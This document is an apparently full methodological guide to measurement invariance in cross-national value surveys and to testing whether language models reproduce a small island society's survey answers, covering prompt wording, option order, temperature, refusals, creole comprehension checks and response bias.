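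Sokolov tested all 12 questions across all ten zones. The questions form four groups of three.

- Autonomy covers whether respondents choose independence and imagination, but not obedience, as qualities for children.
- Choice covers the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality.
- Equality covers women's education, jobs and political leadership.
- Voice covers free speech and people's say in government, at work and in their communities.

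When Welzel pooled 95 countries, almost all the loadings were above 0.7. Sokolov analysed each zone separately, using the 2010–14 wave, and found that every zone had at least one question with a loading that was negative, below 0.3 or statistically indistinguishable from zero. The index therefore failed even configural invariance. Only the choice questions worked everywhere. Under a more lenient test, they also met the conditions for comparing averages across the ten zones and across all the countries in the survey.

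The failure of the autonomy questions matters for any test that uses obedience. The index counts obedience as evidence against autonomy and independence as evidence for it, but at least 27% of respondents in Trinidad and Tobago chose both obedience and independence in 2006.

The card may also be partly responsible. If everyone picks exactly five of ten equally popular qualities, the total number of choices has zero variance. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each choice and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two of them, then $10\sigma^2 + 90\rho\sigma^2 = 0$, so $\rho = -1/9$. Choices are therefore negatively correlated on average even if no respondent sees a conflict between the qualities, which can weaken the link between independence and imagination.

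Schwartz and Cieciuch tested a questionnaire designed to compare values across cultures. Respondents compare themselves with 57 descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values. Researchers collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020, using 32 language versions. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested neighbouring values together in four models.

| Values in the model | CFI, configural | CFI, metric | CFI, scalar |
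|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (such as caring and tolerance) | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change (such as independence and novelty) | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation (such as tradition and security) | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement (achievement and power) | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

Forcing the loadings to be equal barely worsened the fit in the first three models. Forcing the intercepts to be equal as well lowered CFI by 0.07 to 0.12 in all four models, about 7 to 12 times Chen's limit. The self-enhancement model already fitted poorly at the configural level, with an RMSEA of 0.088. The worst fits were in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arabs in Israel. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people distinguish less between kinds of self-interest where resources are scarce.

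The 49 groups include the Faroe Islands, which have about half as many inhabitants as the invented island, but no Caribbean island. The Faroese sample of 365 people met the CFI standard in all four models, so such a questionnaire can work in a very small society with its own language. But most of the 49 samples were convenience samples, and their average age ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa. Some of the differences in intercepts may therefore be between students and older adults rather than between cultures.

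Metric invariance is probably not enough to compare the order in which societies rank their values, although Schwartz and Cieciuch say it is. If a translation raises the intercepts of the tradition questions in one society, tradition moves up that society's ranking even though nobody there values it more.

### The dispute over whether failure matters

Welzel and Inglehart do not accept that results like Sokolov's invalidate their indices. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015), they argue that researchers should judge a measure by its links with outside facts rather than by whether its questions correlate with one another. Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart extended this argument in a 2021 article that called non-invariance an overstated problem. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied that several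 of the 2021 article's key arguments are wrong.

Part of the dispute is about whether an index is reflective or formative. In a reflective measure, the latent value causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative measure, researchers define the index as the sum of its parts. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which is the total units of beer, wine and spirits even if beer drinkers avoid wine. Welzel and colleagues say that emancipative values are formative, so weak correlations between the parts are not a defect. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical justification for treating the values as formative. Sokolov adds that Welzel and Inglehart had earlier validated their indices with factor analysis, which only makes sense for a reflective measure.

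In *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, Sokolov (2021) later accepted the formative argument for a different index, which measures authoritarian misunderstandings of democracy. Someone who thinks the army should take over from an incompetent government need not also think religious authorities should interpret the laws, but a person who believes both misunderstands democracy more than a person who believes only one. The formative defence is therefore sound for some indices, but it does not solve the problem of unequal intercepts. A total of alcohol units, for example, is still wrong if people in one country pour larger glasses.

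In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) also argue that the tests produce false alarms. They describe non-invariance as an arithmetic artefact of comparing societies with very different averages on scales with fixed ends. The children's question shows how this can happen. In Japan, only 3% chose obedience. If 50% chose some other quality, the correlation between the two choices could not exceed 0.18, even if everyone who chose obedience also chose the other quality. In a society where half the respondents chose each quality, the correlation could reach 1.

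This is a weakness of methods that treat yes-or-no answers as continuous numbers. But Meuleman and colleagues point out that factor analysis has versions for ordered categories, and Sokolov had used one of them, so the artefact is unlikely to explain all of Sokolov's result. Even these versions have little information to use when almost everyone gives the same answer. In a sample of 1,000 Japanese people, only about 30 would have chosen obedience.

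Another argument concerns averages. Welzel and colleagues say that individual errors cancel out when researchers average the answers of a thousand people, so a test on individuals says little about country scores. Sokolov (2018) replies that there is also an error that everyone in a country shares:

$$y_{ijg} = \eta_{ijg} + u_{jg} + \varepsilon_{ijg}$$

where $i$ is the person, $j$ the question and $g$ the country. Averaging removes $\varepsilon$ but leaves $u$, which may come from a translation or a national habit of answering. Suppose people in two countries are equally favourable towards something, with a true average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. If people in one country tend to choose the extremes and people in the other avoid them, the averages could come out close to 4 and 3. Sokolov's reply is correct, and interviewing more people would not help.

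Bratt's results partly support Welzel on how large $u$ is in practice. Bratt compared simple country averages for trust with scores that correct for non-invariance, using answers from 546,954 people in 39 European countries. Across countries, the two correlated at 0.983 or higher in every round, but the correlation over time within a single country could be much lower, as with political trust in Belgium, where it was 0.79. The simple averages also had confidence intervals that were too narrow. A shift that affects every question, such as the one caused by removing the interviewer, would distort both scores alike.

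Finally, Welzel and Inglehart take the predictive power of their indices as proof that the indices measure something real. The indices account for 60 to 80% of the variation in dozens of measures of development, cultural heritage and institutions across some 100 countries. Meuleman and colleagues object that such correlations mean little unless the scores are already comparable. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree that a narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, but show with simulations and survey data that a correlation can be biased even when it is in the expected direction.

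Sokolov (2018) measured this bias in one case, the correlation between answers to the choice questions and people's willingness to fight for their country. Correcting for measurement error weakened the correlation modestly, from −0.50 with raw averages to −0.44.

A strong correlation across many countries is weak evidence that a small state's score is accurate. If an index correlates at 0.850 with economic development across 100 countries, an error of a full standard deviation in the score of one island of average development would lower the correlation only to about 0.846. Welzel and colleagues are right that failing an invariance test does not prove that country averages are useless, and their indices may be good enough for finding patterns among a hundred countries, but this does not show that the score of any particular island is accurate.

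### What small samples do to the tests

A test with few respondents is likely to miss real differences. In the simplest case, two questions measure the same value with equal loadings, and a researcher wants to know whether one of them has a different intercept in society B than in society A. Subtracting one answer from the other removes the latent value, so the researcher can compare the average gap between the two questions in A and B. The table shows the chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming an error variance of 1 for each question and the same number of respondents in each society.

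| Respondents per society | Chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 points | Chance of detecting a shift of 0.25 points | Margin of error of the estimated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42% | 14% | ±0.55 |
| 100 | 71% | 24% | ±0.39 |
| 300 | 99% | 58% | ±0.23 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 98% | ±0.12 |

With 50 respondents, the researcher would usually miss the half-point shift from the example of societies A and B. These figures are for simple random samples, and interviewing several people in each village would further lower the chance of detecting the shift. Fit indices also vary by chance in small samples, and Chen's limits are meant for samples of more than 300. A ministry that interviewed 100 people could easily report that its questions had passed. Bratt warns that strict requirements for invariance give researchers a reason to collect smaller samples.

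A small society can also disappear inside a large comparison. With the usual estimation method, the overall misfit is an average of the misfit in each group, weighted by sample size:

$$F = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N} F_g$$

The 365 Faroese are 0.7% of Schwartz and Cieciuch's respondents, while the 6,867 Americans are 13%, so the overall fit indices would hardly have changed if the Faroese answers had fitted badly. Sokolov (2018) avoided this problem by weighting each national sample to 1,500 people. The island's ministry could instead compare the island with one neighbour at a time, using samples of similar size.

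Estimates from small samples are also unstable. With three questions on a standardised scale, the loading of the first is

$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between questions 1 and 2, and so on. The three questions that Zercher and colleagues studied had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. If all three true correlations are 0.35, the loading is 0.59. In a sample of 100, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.17. An unlucky sample with correlations of 0.52, 0.35 and 0.18 would give a loading slightly above 1, which is impossible because it implies a negative error variance.

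Even large samples do not always give consistent results. Bratt analysed the 12 countries that had taken part in every round of the European Social Survey and found that the loadings and thresholds that counted as non-invariant varied substantially from round to round. Bratt expects more of this randomness in smaller surveys.

### Less strict methods

Exact equality across many societies is rare, so statisticians have developed methods that allow some differences. The oldest, partial invariance, requires only two questions per value to have the same loadings and intercepts in every society, and lets the others differ. Cieciuch and Davidov found partial scalar invariance for nine of ten values among 1,204 people in Poland and Germany, using a questionnaire with 40 descriptions. A longer questionnaire makes it easier to find two questions that meet this requirement.

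The method works only if the two matching questions are the unbiased ones. Suppose politeness raises islanders' answers to two of the three tradition questions by half a point but doesn't affect the third. Because the two affected questions show the same shift, a researcher could easily treat the third as faulty and wrongly conclude that islanders value tradition more. Partial invariance also needs samples large enough to identify which questions differ. Judging by the table above, that means at least several hundred people per society.

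Approximate Bayesian invariance lets every loading and intercept differ slightly between societies. Researchers assume in advance that the differences average zero and have a small variance, often 0.01 or 0.05. With a variance of 0.01, 95% of the differences lie within about ±0.2. With 0.05, the range is about ±0.44. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to eight countries with 201 to 547 respondents each. The exact test had established scalar invariance for 10 of 19 values, and the approximate test established it for all 19. Zercher and colleagues treated 15 European countries in six survey rounds as 90 groups, with 173,071 respondents in total. They could compare averages across 37 groups with the exact test and 73 with the approximate test.

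Some of this success may be due to overly lenient criteria. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* cites later simulations suggesting that countries can be ranked accurately only if the variance is 0.01 or less.

In small samples, the advance assumption also strongly affects the result, as shrinkage does in the Fay–Herriot model. With 100 respondents per society, the estimated shift has a sampling variance of 0.04. If the assumed variance is 0.01, the data get a weight of about 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 20%. A shift of 0.5 points would then be estimated as roughly 0.1, and the analysis could count much of the remaining 0.4 as a difference in values. With 1,000 respondents, the estimate would be about 0.36.

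The alignment method, which Bratt used, looks for country averages that leave most loadings and intercepts nearly equal across countries and a few very different. Its developers first suggested that results are usually trustworthy if no more than 20% of these parameters differ, and later accepted higher shares. Sokolov (2021) applied the method to three questions about liberal democracy in 60 countries. The intercept for the question on civil rights differed in 55% of the countries. In simulations based on these results, the estimated country averages still had correlations above 0.99 with the true ones. But the simulated samples had 1,000 to 2,000 people per country, so the simulations don't show whether the method would work for a survey of 100 islanders. Even when the correlation across 60 countries is high, the estimate for one of them can be far off.

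Anchoring vignettes, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004, measure how people use the rating scale. Respondents rate themselves and an invented person whose description is the same everywhere. For example, they might read about a mother who tells her son to be home by six but accepts his excuse when he is late, then rate how important obedience is to her. Suppose islanders rate themselves at 4.5 on average and the mother at 3.5, while their neighbours rate themselves at 4.0 and the mother at 3.0. Both groups place themselves one point above the mother, so the half-point difference in their self-ratings is probably due to how they use the scale.

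Vignettes are useful for studying a single island because they don't require data from dozens of countries. But the correction adds sampling error. If ratings of the mother have a standard deviation of 1.3, their average has a margin of about ±0.25 with 100 respondents. The correction also works only if people judge the mother by the same standard as themselves, and if people in both places understand her in the same way. If people on one island see accepting an excuse as ordinary kindness and people on the other see it as weakness, the correction will add a new difference between their scores instead of removing one.

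### Which comparisons survive when scalar invariance fails

Testing whether a language model can predict the islanders' answers doesn't require invariance across societies, because no other society's loading or intercept enters the calculation. The average answer on the island is $\tau + \lambda\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the islanders' average position on the latent value. If the intercept $\tau$ is 3.5, the loading $\lambda$ is 0.8 and $\kappa$ is 1, the average is 4.3. A model that predicts 4.2 is wrong by 0.1, whether the intercept is high because of politeness, translation or something else. If 70% of islanders choose obedience and the model predicts 68%, the error is 2 points even if islanders and Americans mean different things by obedience.

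This holds only if the tester gives the model the same wording that the islanders heard. It also means the model is tested on predicting the islanders' answers, which may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with interviewers. A model could predict those answers well without capturing how parents think when no interviewer is present.

Ranking societies is different, because the difference between two average answers is

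$$(\tau_A - \tau_B) + (\lambda_A\kappa_A - \lambda_B\kappa_B)$$

Only if the loadings and intercepts are equal does this reduce to $\lambda(\kappa_A - \kappa_B)$, which depends on values alone.

| Claim | Invariance required |
|---|---|
| The model predicts islanders' answers to a question within 5 points | None |
| The model's predictions are less accurate for the island than for its neighbour | None, if the claim is only about answers |
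| Religious faith and obedience go together more strongly on the island than in its neighbour | Metric |
| Islanders value tradition more than their neighbours do | Scalar |
| Creole speakers value tradition more than English speakers do | Scalar, across the two language versions |

Comparisons between groups within the island can therefore fail too. If the ministry surveys people in creole and English, it can check the model's predictions for each group separately, but it needs to establish scalar invariance before saying which group is more traditional. The neighbour baseline doesn't need scalar invariance, because it only uses one society's answers to predict another's. If it predicts badly, though, the cause may be a difference in language or survey method between the two islands rather than a difference in values.

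A further difficulty is that the questionnaire may not work at all when the respondent is a model. Tao and colleagues' map places OpenAI's models near Protestant Europe, but that position depends on two scales that Alemán and Woods found mostly not comparable. The map may well describe the models' answers correctly, since a model can answer ten survey questions much as a Swede would. But it is weak evidence of how far the model's values are from those of a Caribbean island. The ministry would do better to compare the answers question by question.

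## Putting the questions to a model and checking that its answers are stable

Comparing a model with a survey question by question only works if the model's answer to each question is reasonably stable. The answer can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the language, and from one run to the next. A tester has to choose a way of asking and then measure how much that choice affects the result. The studies below tested models available by mid-2026, so anyone assessing a newer model should repeat the checks instead of relying on the published figures.

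### Default answers and personas

A prompt that tests default answers names no country. If it also gives the model no identity, some models alternate between answering as a person and answering as a program. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which covered ten models, 63 survey questions and 11 languages, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, adding in the second case that an artificial intelligence doesn't require leisure time. Averaging these answers would suggest a moderate interest in leisure, which neither answer expresses. The researchers therefore excluded such prompts from most of their analysis and used prompts that asked for a human's perspective.

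Telling a model to answer as "a human" already gives it a minimal persona, and there are many ways to phrase that instruction. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) uses ten phrases, including "an average human being", "a typical person" and "a world citizen". Parents who use the education ministry's chat assistant won't tell it to be an average human being, so a prompt that assigns no identity should produce answers closer to the ones they would see. A tester can run both versions and separately count the answers in which the model speaks as a program.

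Testers need fuller personas to support the claim that a model can answer as varied members of a society. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) gave their models a single persona, an upper-middle-class married man of 52 with higher education, and changed only his city, using Berlin, Dhaka and New York. This makes the countries easy to compare, but one prosperous man cannot represent the spread of opinion in any of them. On the invented island, a set of 1,000 personas should include about 750 creole speakers and match the census in age and occupation. The tester would still have to check the answers for caricature.

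Rystrøm and colleagues avoided both approaches. They asked the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the replies. A second model then labelled each reply as for or against, so one prompt produced a small distribution of answers. The method is suited to testing whether a model can predict a society's answers, because the model describes what other people think. It is weaker evidence about the model's own default answers.

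### Answer probabilities or sampled text

Some systems let testers read the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, so a single run gives the whole response distribution. But Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, note that commercial services rarely reveal these probabilities. Even when they do, the most probable first word may not match the answer the model then writes. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites earlier tests in which the two disagreed more than half the time for some models. The method also fails for questions that allow several answers, such as the card of children's qualities, and its results are hard to compare across languages because models split words into pieces differently in each one.

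The alternative is to let the model write its answer many times and count the results. These counts depend on a setting called temperature. If $p_i$ is the model's original probability for option $i$, the probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives "obedience matters" a probability of 60% and "it doesn't" 40%. At a temperature of 1, it chooses the first answer in 60% of runs, at 0.5 in 69%, and at 0 in 100%. Many testers use a temperature of 0 because it makes their results easier to repeat, but the less likely answer then disappears from the results. A test of whether a model reproduces a society's range of opinion should use a temperature of 1. Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one large model at that setting produced 80 different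 texts.

Repeating one prompt a thousand times is a poor use of a budget if the wording affects the answer. With $W$ wordings and $R$ runs of each, the standard error of the average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{WR}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between wordings and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between runs of the same wording. For a yes-or-no answer that comes out evenly split, $\sigma_r$ is 50 percentage points. If $\sigma_w$ is 10 points, 1,000 runs of one wording have a standard error of 10.1 points. Ten runs each of 100 wordings cost the same and have a standard error of 1.9 points. The wordings must still ask what the survey asked, so it is safer to vary the instructions around a question than the question itself.

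### Fixed options or free answers

Fixed options make it easy to compare a model's answers with survey responses, but models can choose an option because of its label or position. In one experiment that Didenko and colleagues review, LLaMA-30B answered a balanced set of 1,000 questions and chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. The preferred label differs between models, so testers cannot apply a standard correction. Instead, they usually rotate the options and average the results. If a model chooses obedience in 60% of runs when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the tester would report 50% and mention the 20-point effect of order.

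Reversing a numerical scale is a harsher test. A model that gives 8 on a scale from 1 to 10 when 10 means "always justifiable" should give 3 when 10 means "never justifiable". If it gives 8 again, its opinion appears to have changed. Kabir and colleagues tried this with five models on ten questions from the World Values Survey. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how close it was to the survey answer. When they reversed the options, GPT-4o's average score for Bangladesh fell from 85 to 62, while Mistral Large 2's rose from 57 to 76.

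The researchers also removed the options and asked for opinions on statements. In one version they demanded a clear stance, and in another they invited the model to express itself freely. GPT-4o then matched each reply to a survey option. The researchers checked 200 of these matches by hand and agreed with about 96%. They concluded that models align better with human answers when the format constrains them less, but the five models' average scores for English prompts are more mixed.

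| Country | Original options | Reversed options | Free answer, clear stance demanded | Free answer, no demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 71 | 60 | 72 |
| Bangladesh | 73 | 73 | 78 | 72 |
| United States | 59 | 55 | 69 | 67 |

Free answers clearly did better only for the United States. The free prompt also replaces the survey's question about how justifiable abortion is with the statement "Abortion is always justifiable", which someone who considers abortion justifiable in most cases could reject.

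Free answers demand more of a model's language skills, which is a serious drawback for a creole. Kabir and colleagues gave the models a second questionnaire, based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For Bangladesh, nine of the ten correlations between the models' free answers in Bengali and the published scores were negative, compared with one of ten in English. Each correlation rests on only six points, so no single one means much, but the researchers also read the Bengali replies and found that many lacked detail or reasons. The free answers did less badly in Filipino, where two of eight correlations were negative, one of them small and the other −0.20.

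A model's questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to what it writes freely. According to Didenko and colleagues, another recent benchmark, STONIC, compared the values a model expressed in a 40-question survey with those it expressed when completing everyday situations in its own words. The median rank correlation within a model was 0.04, which is practically zero. The figure comes from only 14 cases, all involving models with publicly available weights, and noisy answers in either format would also push a correlation towards zero. Still, the ministry has good reason not to infer an assistant's advice from its survey answers. Fixed options are better for comparison with the island's survey, but the assistant's advice needs a separate test.

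### Refusals

Models sometimes decline to answer, or give an answer that fits none of the options. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, 93.5% of replies were usable. The share was 90% when the prompt specified no perspective and 97% when it was in English and named a nationality. Some models gave far fewer usable replies in particular languages. When prompted for a general human perspective, GPT-4 gave a usable answer in 91% of runs in English but only 36% in Persian.

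Dropping refusals can distort the result. Suppose a model picks obedience in 30 runs out of 100, leaves it out in 20 and refuses in 50. Among the 50 answers, 60% favour obedience. If the model had answered every time, the figure could have been anywhere from 30% to 80%. The tester should report this range next to the 60%. Replacing refusals with the midpoint of the scale is worse, because it records a moderate opinion that the model never gave and makes its answers look more stable than they are.

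Refusals also tend to concentrate on the questions where societies differ most. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1-8B gave no usable answer on abortion or homosexuality under any of 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, gave none on national pride. The researchers attribute this to safety training. Kabir and colleagues found that their models gave unclassifiable free answers in about 5 to 7% of cases for Germany and the United States but none for Bangladesh or the Philippines. They see this as a reflection of German and American respect for individual choice. The difference between countries suggests that safety training isn't the only cause. But survey respondents in Germany and the United States do answer these questions, so a refusal is a poor prediction of what they would say.

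Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make a model's answers less stable. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B had refused to answer the survey's own wording, "How important is God in your life?" The reworded question produced the least stable answers of the ten questions. When the researchers restored the original wording, its answers were the sixth least stable. Rewording also means that the model is no longer answering the same question that people answered.

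### Separating weak creole from foreign values

If a model's answers in creole differ from those Caribbean people give, the model may reflect foreign values, or it may have misinterpreted the question. Research on more widely spoken languages shows how easy it is to confuse the two.

Rystrøm and colleagues compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with survey data. Five of six models matched American opinion better than local opinion in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Google's Gemma models with better language skills were closer to local opinion in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the models with better language skills were further from local opinion.

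A model's self-consistency, meaning how well its answers on the same topics agree across repeated prompts, predicted the match better than language skill did. This may be partly a statistical effect, because random variation weakens any correlation. The correlation that a tester observes is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{c_M\, c_H}$$

where $c_M$ and $c_H$ are the consistencies of the model's and the humans' answers. For repeated samples of the human answers, consistency was between 0.66 and 0.84. If $c_H$ is 0.75 and a model's consistency is 0.3, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.38. The best match in the study was about 0.4, so a low score in a language that a model handles badly could come mostly from noise.

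*LLMs and Cultural Values* separated language from country by writing prompts in three forms. For each question, the researchers correlated the models' average answers for 11 countries with the survey averages. The table shows the mean correlation for 23 questions from the World Values Survey and for Hofstede's six dimensions.

| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
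| Local language, no country named | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, country named | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, country named | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing the prompt's language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a country did, but the changes followed the real differences between countries less closely. Even naming the country in English often failed to produce answers like those of its people. When the prompt asked for the perspective of an Indian person, the models' answers across the 23 questions had a correlation of 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.67 with Germans'. All 11 languages have long written traditions and millions of speakers, so prompts in a creole that people seldom write would probably match its speakers' answers less closely.

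The island's ministry can use the same idea with three languages and three ways of naming a country. French is one of the three languages because a model may treat the island's creole as faulty French. The table shows invented results for obedience as a quality for children, assuming that 50% of islanders and 72% of their neighbours choose it.

| Language of the prompt | No country named | Island named | Neighbour named |
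|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 42% | 68% |
| French | 30% | 41% | 66% |
| Creole | 44% | 46% | 45% |

In creole, naming a different country barely changes the model's answers. All three creole figures are close to 45%, which a model would get by picking five of the card's 11 qualities at random. The island column alone would therefore mislead a tester, because the model's error there is smallest in creole, at 4 points instead of 8 or 9. In English, the model puts the neighbour 26 points above the island, close to the true gap of 22, so it has some information about both societies but cannot use it in creole. If the creole row had resembled the French row, that would have suggested that the model was reading the creole through French.

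Partial understanding is harder to spot. If a model understands a fraction $c$ of the prompts, chooses obedience with probability $v$ when it understands and with probability $g$ when it guesses, the observed share is

$$p = cv + (1-c)g$$

If a model chooses obedience in 20% of runs when it understands the question, but understands only half of the creole prompts, it would choose obedience in about 33% of the creole runs. Its answers would be closer to the islanders' 50% only because it failed to understand some of the prompts.

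The design therefore needs a comprehension check in each language, with questions whose answers don't depend on values. In one item, the model could read about a mother who tells two children to come in before dark, then identify which child obeyed. In another, it could choose the number on the scale that fits someone who considers religion extremely important. The check should include words that look like French but mean something else, and it should use the same answer format as the survey. Islanders should answer it too, because an item that confuses them can't be used to judge the model. With 40 items, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points.

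If a model passes in English but fails in creole, the ministry should leave its creole answers out of the comparison of values. It should report the failure separately, because an assistant that misunderstands creole is of little use to parents who want to use it in creole.

### Comparing the noise with the gap between two societies

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much models' answers vary for reasons unrelated to culture. They put ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European partner to 12 models, all in English. Each model answered one version of the prompt ten times, then answered 30 versions that combined ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

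$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the repeated answers, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers to the 30 versions. The signal, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise exceeds the differences between models.

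Three of the 120 combinations of model and question had no ratio because of refusals. Among the other 117, the ratio was above 1 in 49 and above 2 in 14. The highest was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. Larger and more expensive models were not always more stable. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of ten questions, while the cheaper GPT-4o-mini did on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio below 1 on homosexuality, but its answers to 25 of the 29 reworded prompts differed from its answer to the first prompt.

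Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the two-scale cultural map that Tao and colleagues had used for OpenAI's models, a distance comparable to that between some countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units. A researcher who tests with only one tone could therefore place a model near a particular country without knowing that the placement depended on the tone.

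The noise figures are useful, but the signal is the wrong one for studying a small society. Despite its name, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ uses no human data and depends on which models are in the study. Suppose three models average 7, 7.5 and 8 on a question, and one of them, model A, has a noise of 1 point. Model A's ratio of noise to signal is about 2.4. Adding a fourth model that averages 2 would lower that ratio to about 0.4, although model A's answers would be no steadier.

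What matters on the island is whether the noise is small enough to tell islanders from their neighbours. The ministry can replace the spread between models with the gap between the two societies' survey averages, $\mu_T$ for the target society and $\mu_N$ for the neighbour:

$$\text{NSR}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{|\mu_T - \mu_N|}$$

The table applies this to Nguyen and Ahmad's noise figures for the question about the importance of God, which uses a scale from 1 to 10. The neighbours' average of 9.0 is invented. The islanders' average is 8.5 in one case and 7.0 in the other.

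| Model | Noise in scale points | Ratio to the spread between models | Ratio to a gap of 0.5 | Ratio to a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.38 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.78 | 0.93 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 3.14 | 1.65 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

Three of the four models pass on the original measure, but only one passes when the two societies are half a point apart. Neighbouring islands often have similar churches and schools, so small gaps are likely. The true noise for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be even larger, because the researchers recorded no variation between its repeated runs and treat its figures as lower limits.

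A high ratio applies to a single answer, and averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. To place a model closer to one society than to the other, the margin of error of its average should be less than half the gap. If only the wording matters, the number of wordings must be at least

$$W = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.96\,\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{|\mu_T - \mu_N|}\right)^2$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formula gives 195 wordings for a gap of 0.5 but only 13 for a gap of 2. It assumes that the wordings are independent. Prompts with the same tone may push the answers in the same direction, much as neighbours in a village give similar survey answers. If so, a hundred friendly prompts provide far less information than a hundred varied ones.

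The gap is also uncertain. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 and each survey has 1,000 respondents, the gap has a margin of error of about ±0.2 points. With only 100 islanders the margin is ±0.5, so the true gap could be zero even if the measured gap is 0.5, and running more prompts would not reduce that uncertainty. The ministry should not use such a question to claim that a model can tell the island from its neighbour, though it can still use it to check whether the model's answer is roughly right. The ministry would also have to measure the noise again with its own prompts, because Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts named no country.

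A low ratio shows only that a model's answers are stable. GPT-4o gave homosexuality the highest possible justifiability rating under all 30 prompts, but that rating would be far from the average answer in many societies.

### Reversed questions

A model's answers can also be stable because it picks answers near one end of the scale whatever the question says. Psychologists check for this in people by asking about the same trait in opposite directions. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gave 56 models a 300-question personality test with many such reversals and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people.

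Their method assumes that an average answer combines a trait, $\theta$, and a bias towards one end of the scale, $b$. On a scale with midpoint $m$, the average answers to the ordinary and the reversed questions are

$$\bar{R}_f = \theta + b, \qquad \bar{R}_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them together. Adding and subtracting the equations gives

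$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r), \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

Suppose a parent on the island rates "Children should do as they are told" at 4 out of 5 and "Children should feel free to disobey" at 2. The parent's estimated score for valuing obedience is 4, with no bias. A model that rates both statements at 4 has an estimated score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. If the tester had asked only about the first statement, both would have scored 4.

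The two averages had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 among people, depending on the trait, and between +0.61 and +0.81 among models. If $\rho$ is the correlation, bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the differences between respondents, which is 81 to 90% for the models and 9 to 16% for people. Five models answered every question with the same number, but removing them left all the models' correlations at 0.55 or above. Negative wording in the reversed questions did not explain the result either.

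The bias was smaller but still present in the ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so a tester can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount. Meyer and colleagues studied personality and attitudes to risk rather than cultural values, and they ran each model in its default state. Their correlations describe differences between models, so they do not show how wrong any one model's answer on obedience is.

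The finding is still a warning about value surveys, because many of their questions use scales that run in the same direction. The World Values Survey asks how justifiable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are, and a higher number always means a more permissive answer. A model that favours high numbers would look liberal on all three, and a tester could mistake that consistency for evidence of a real value.

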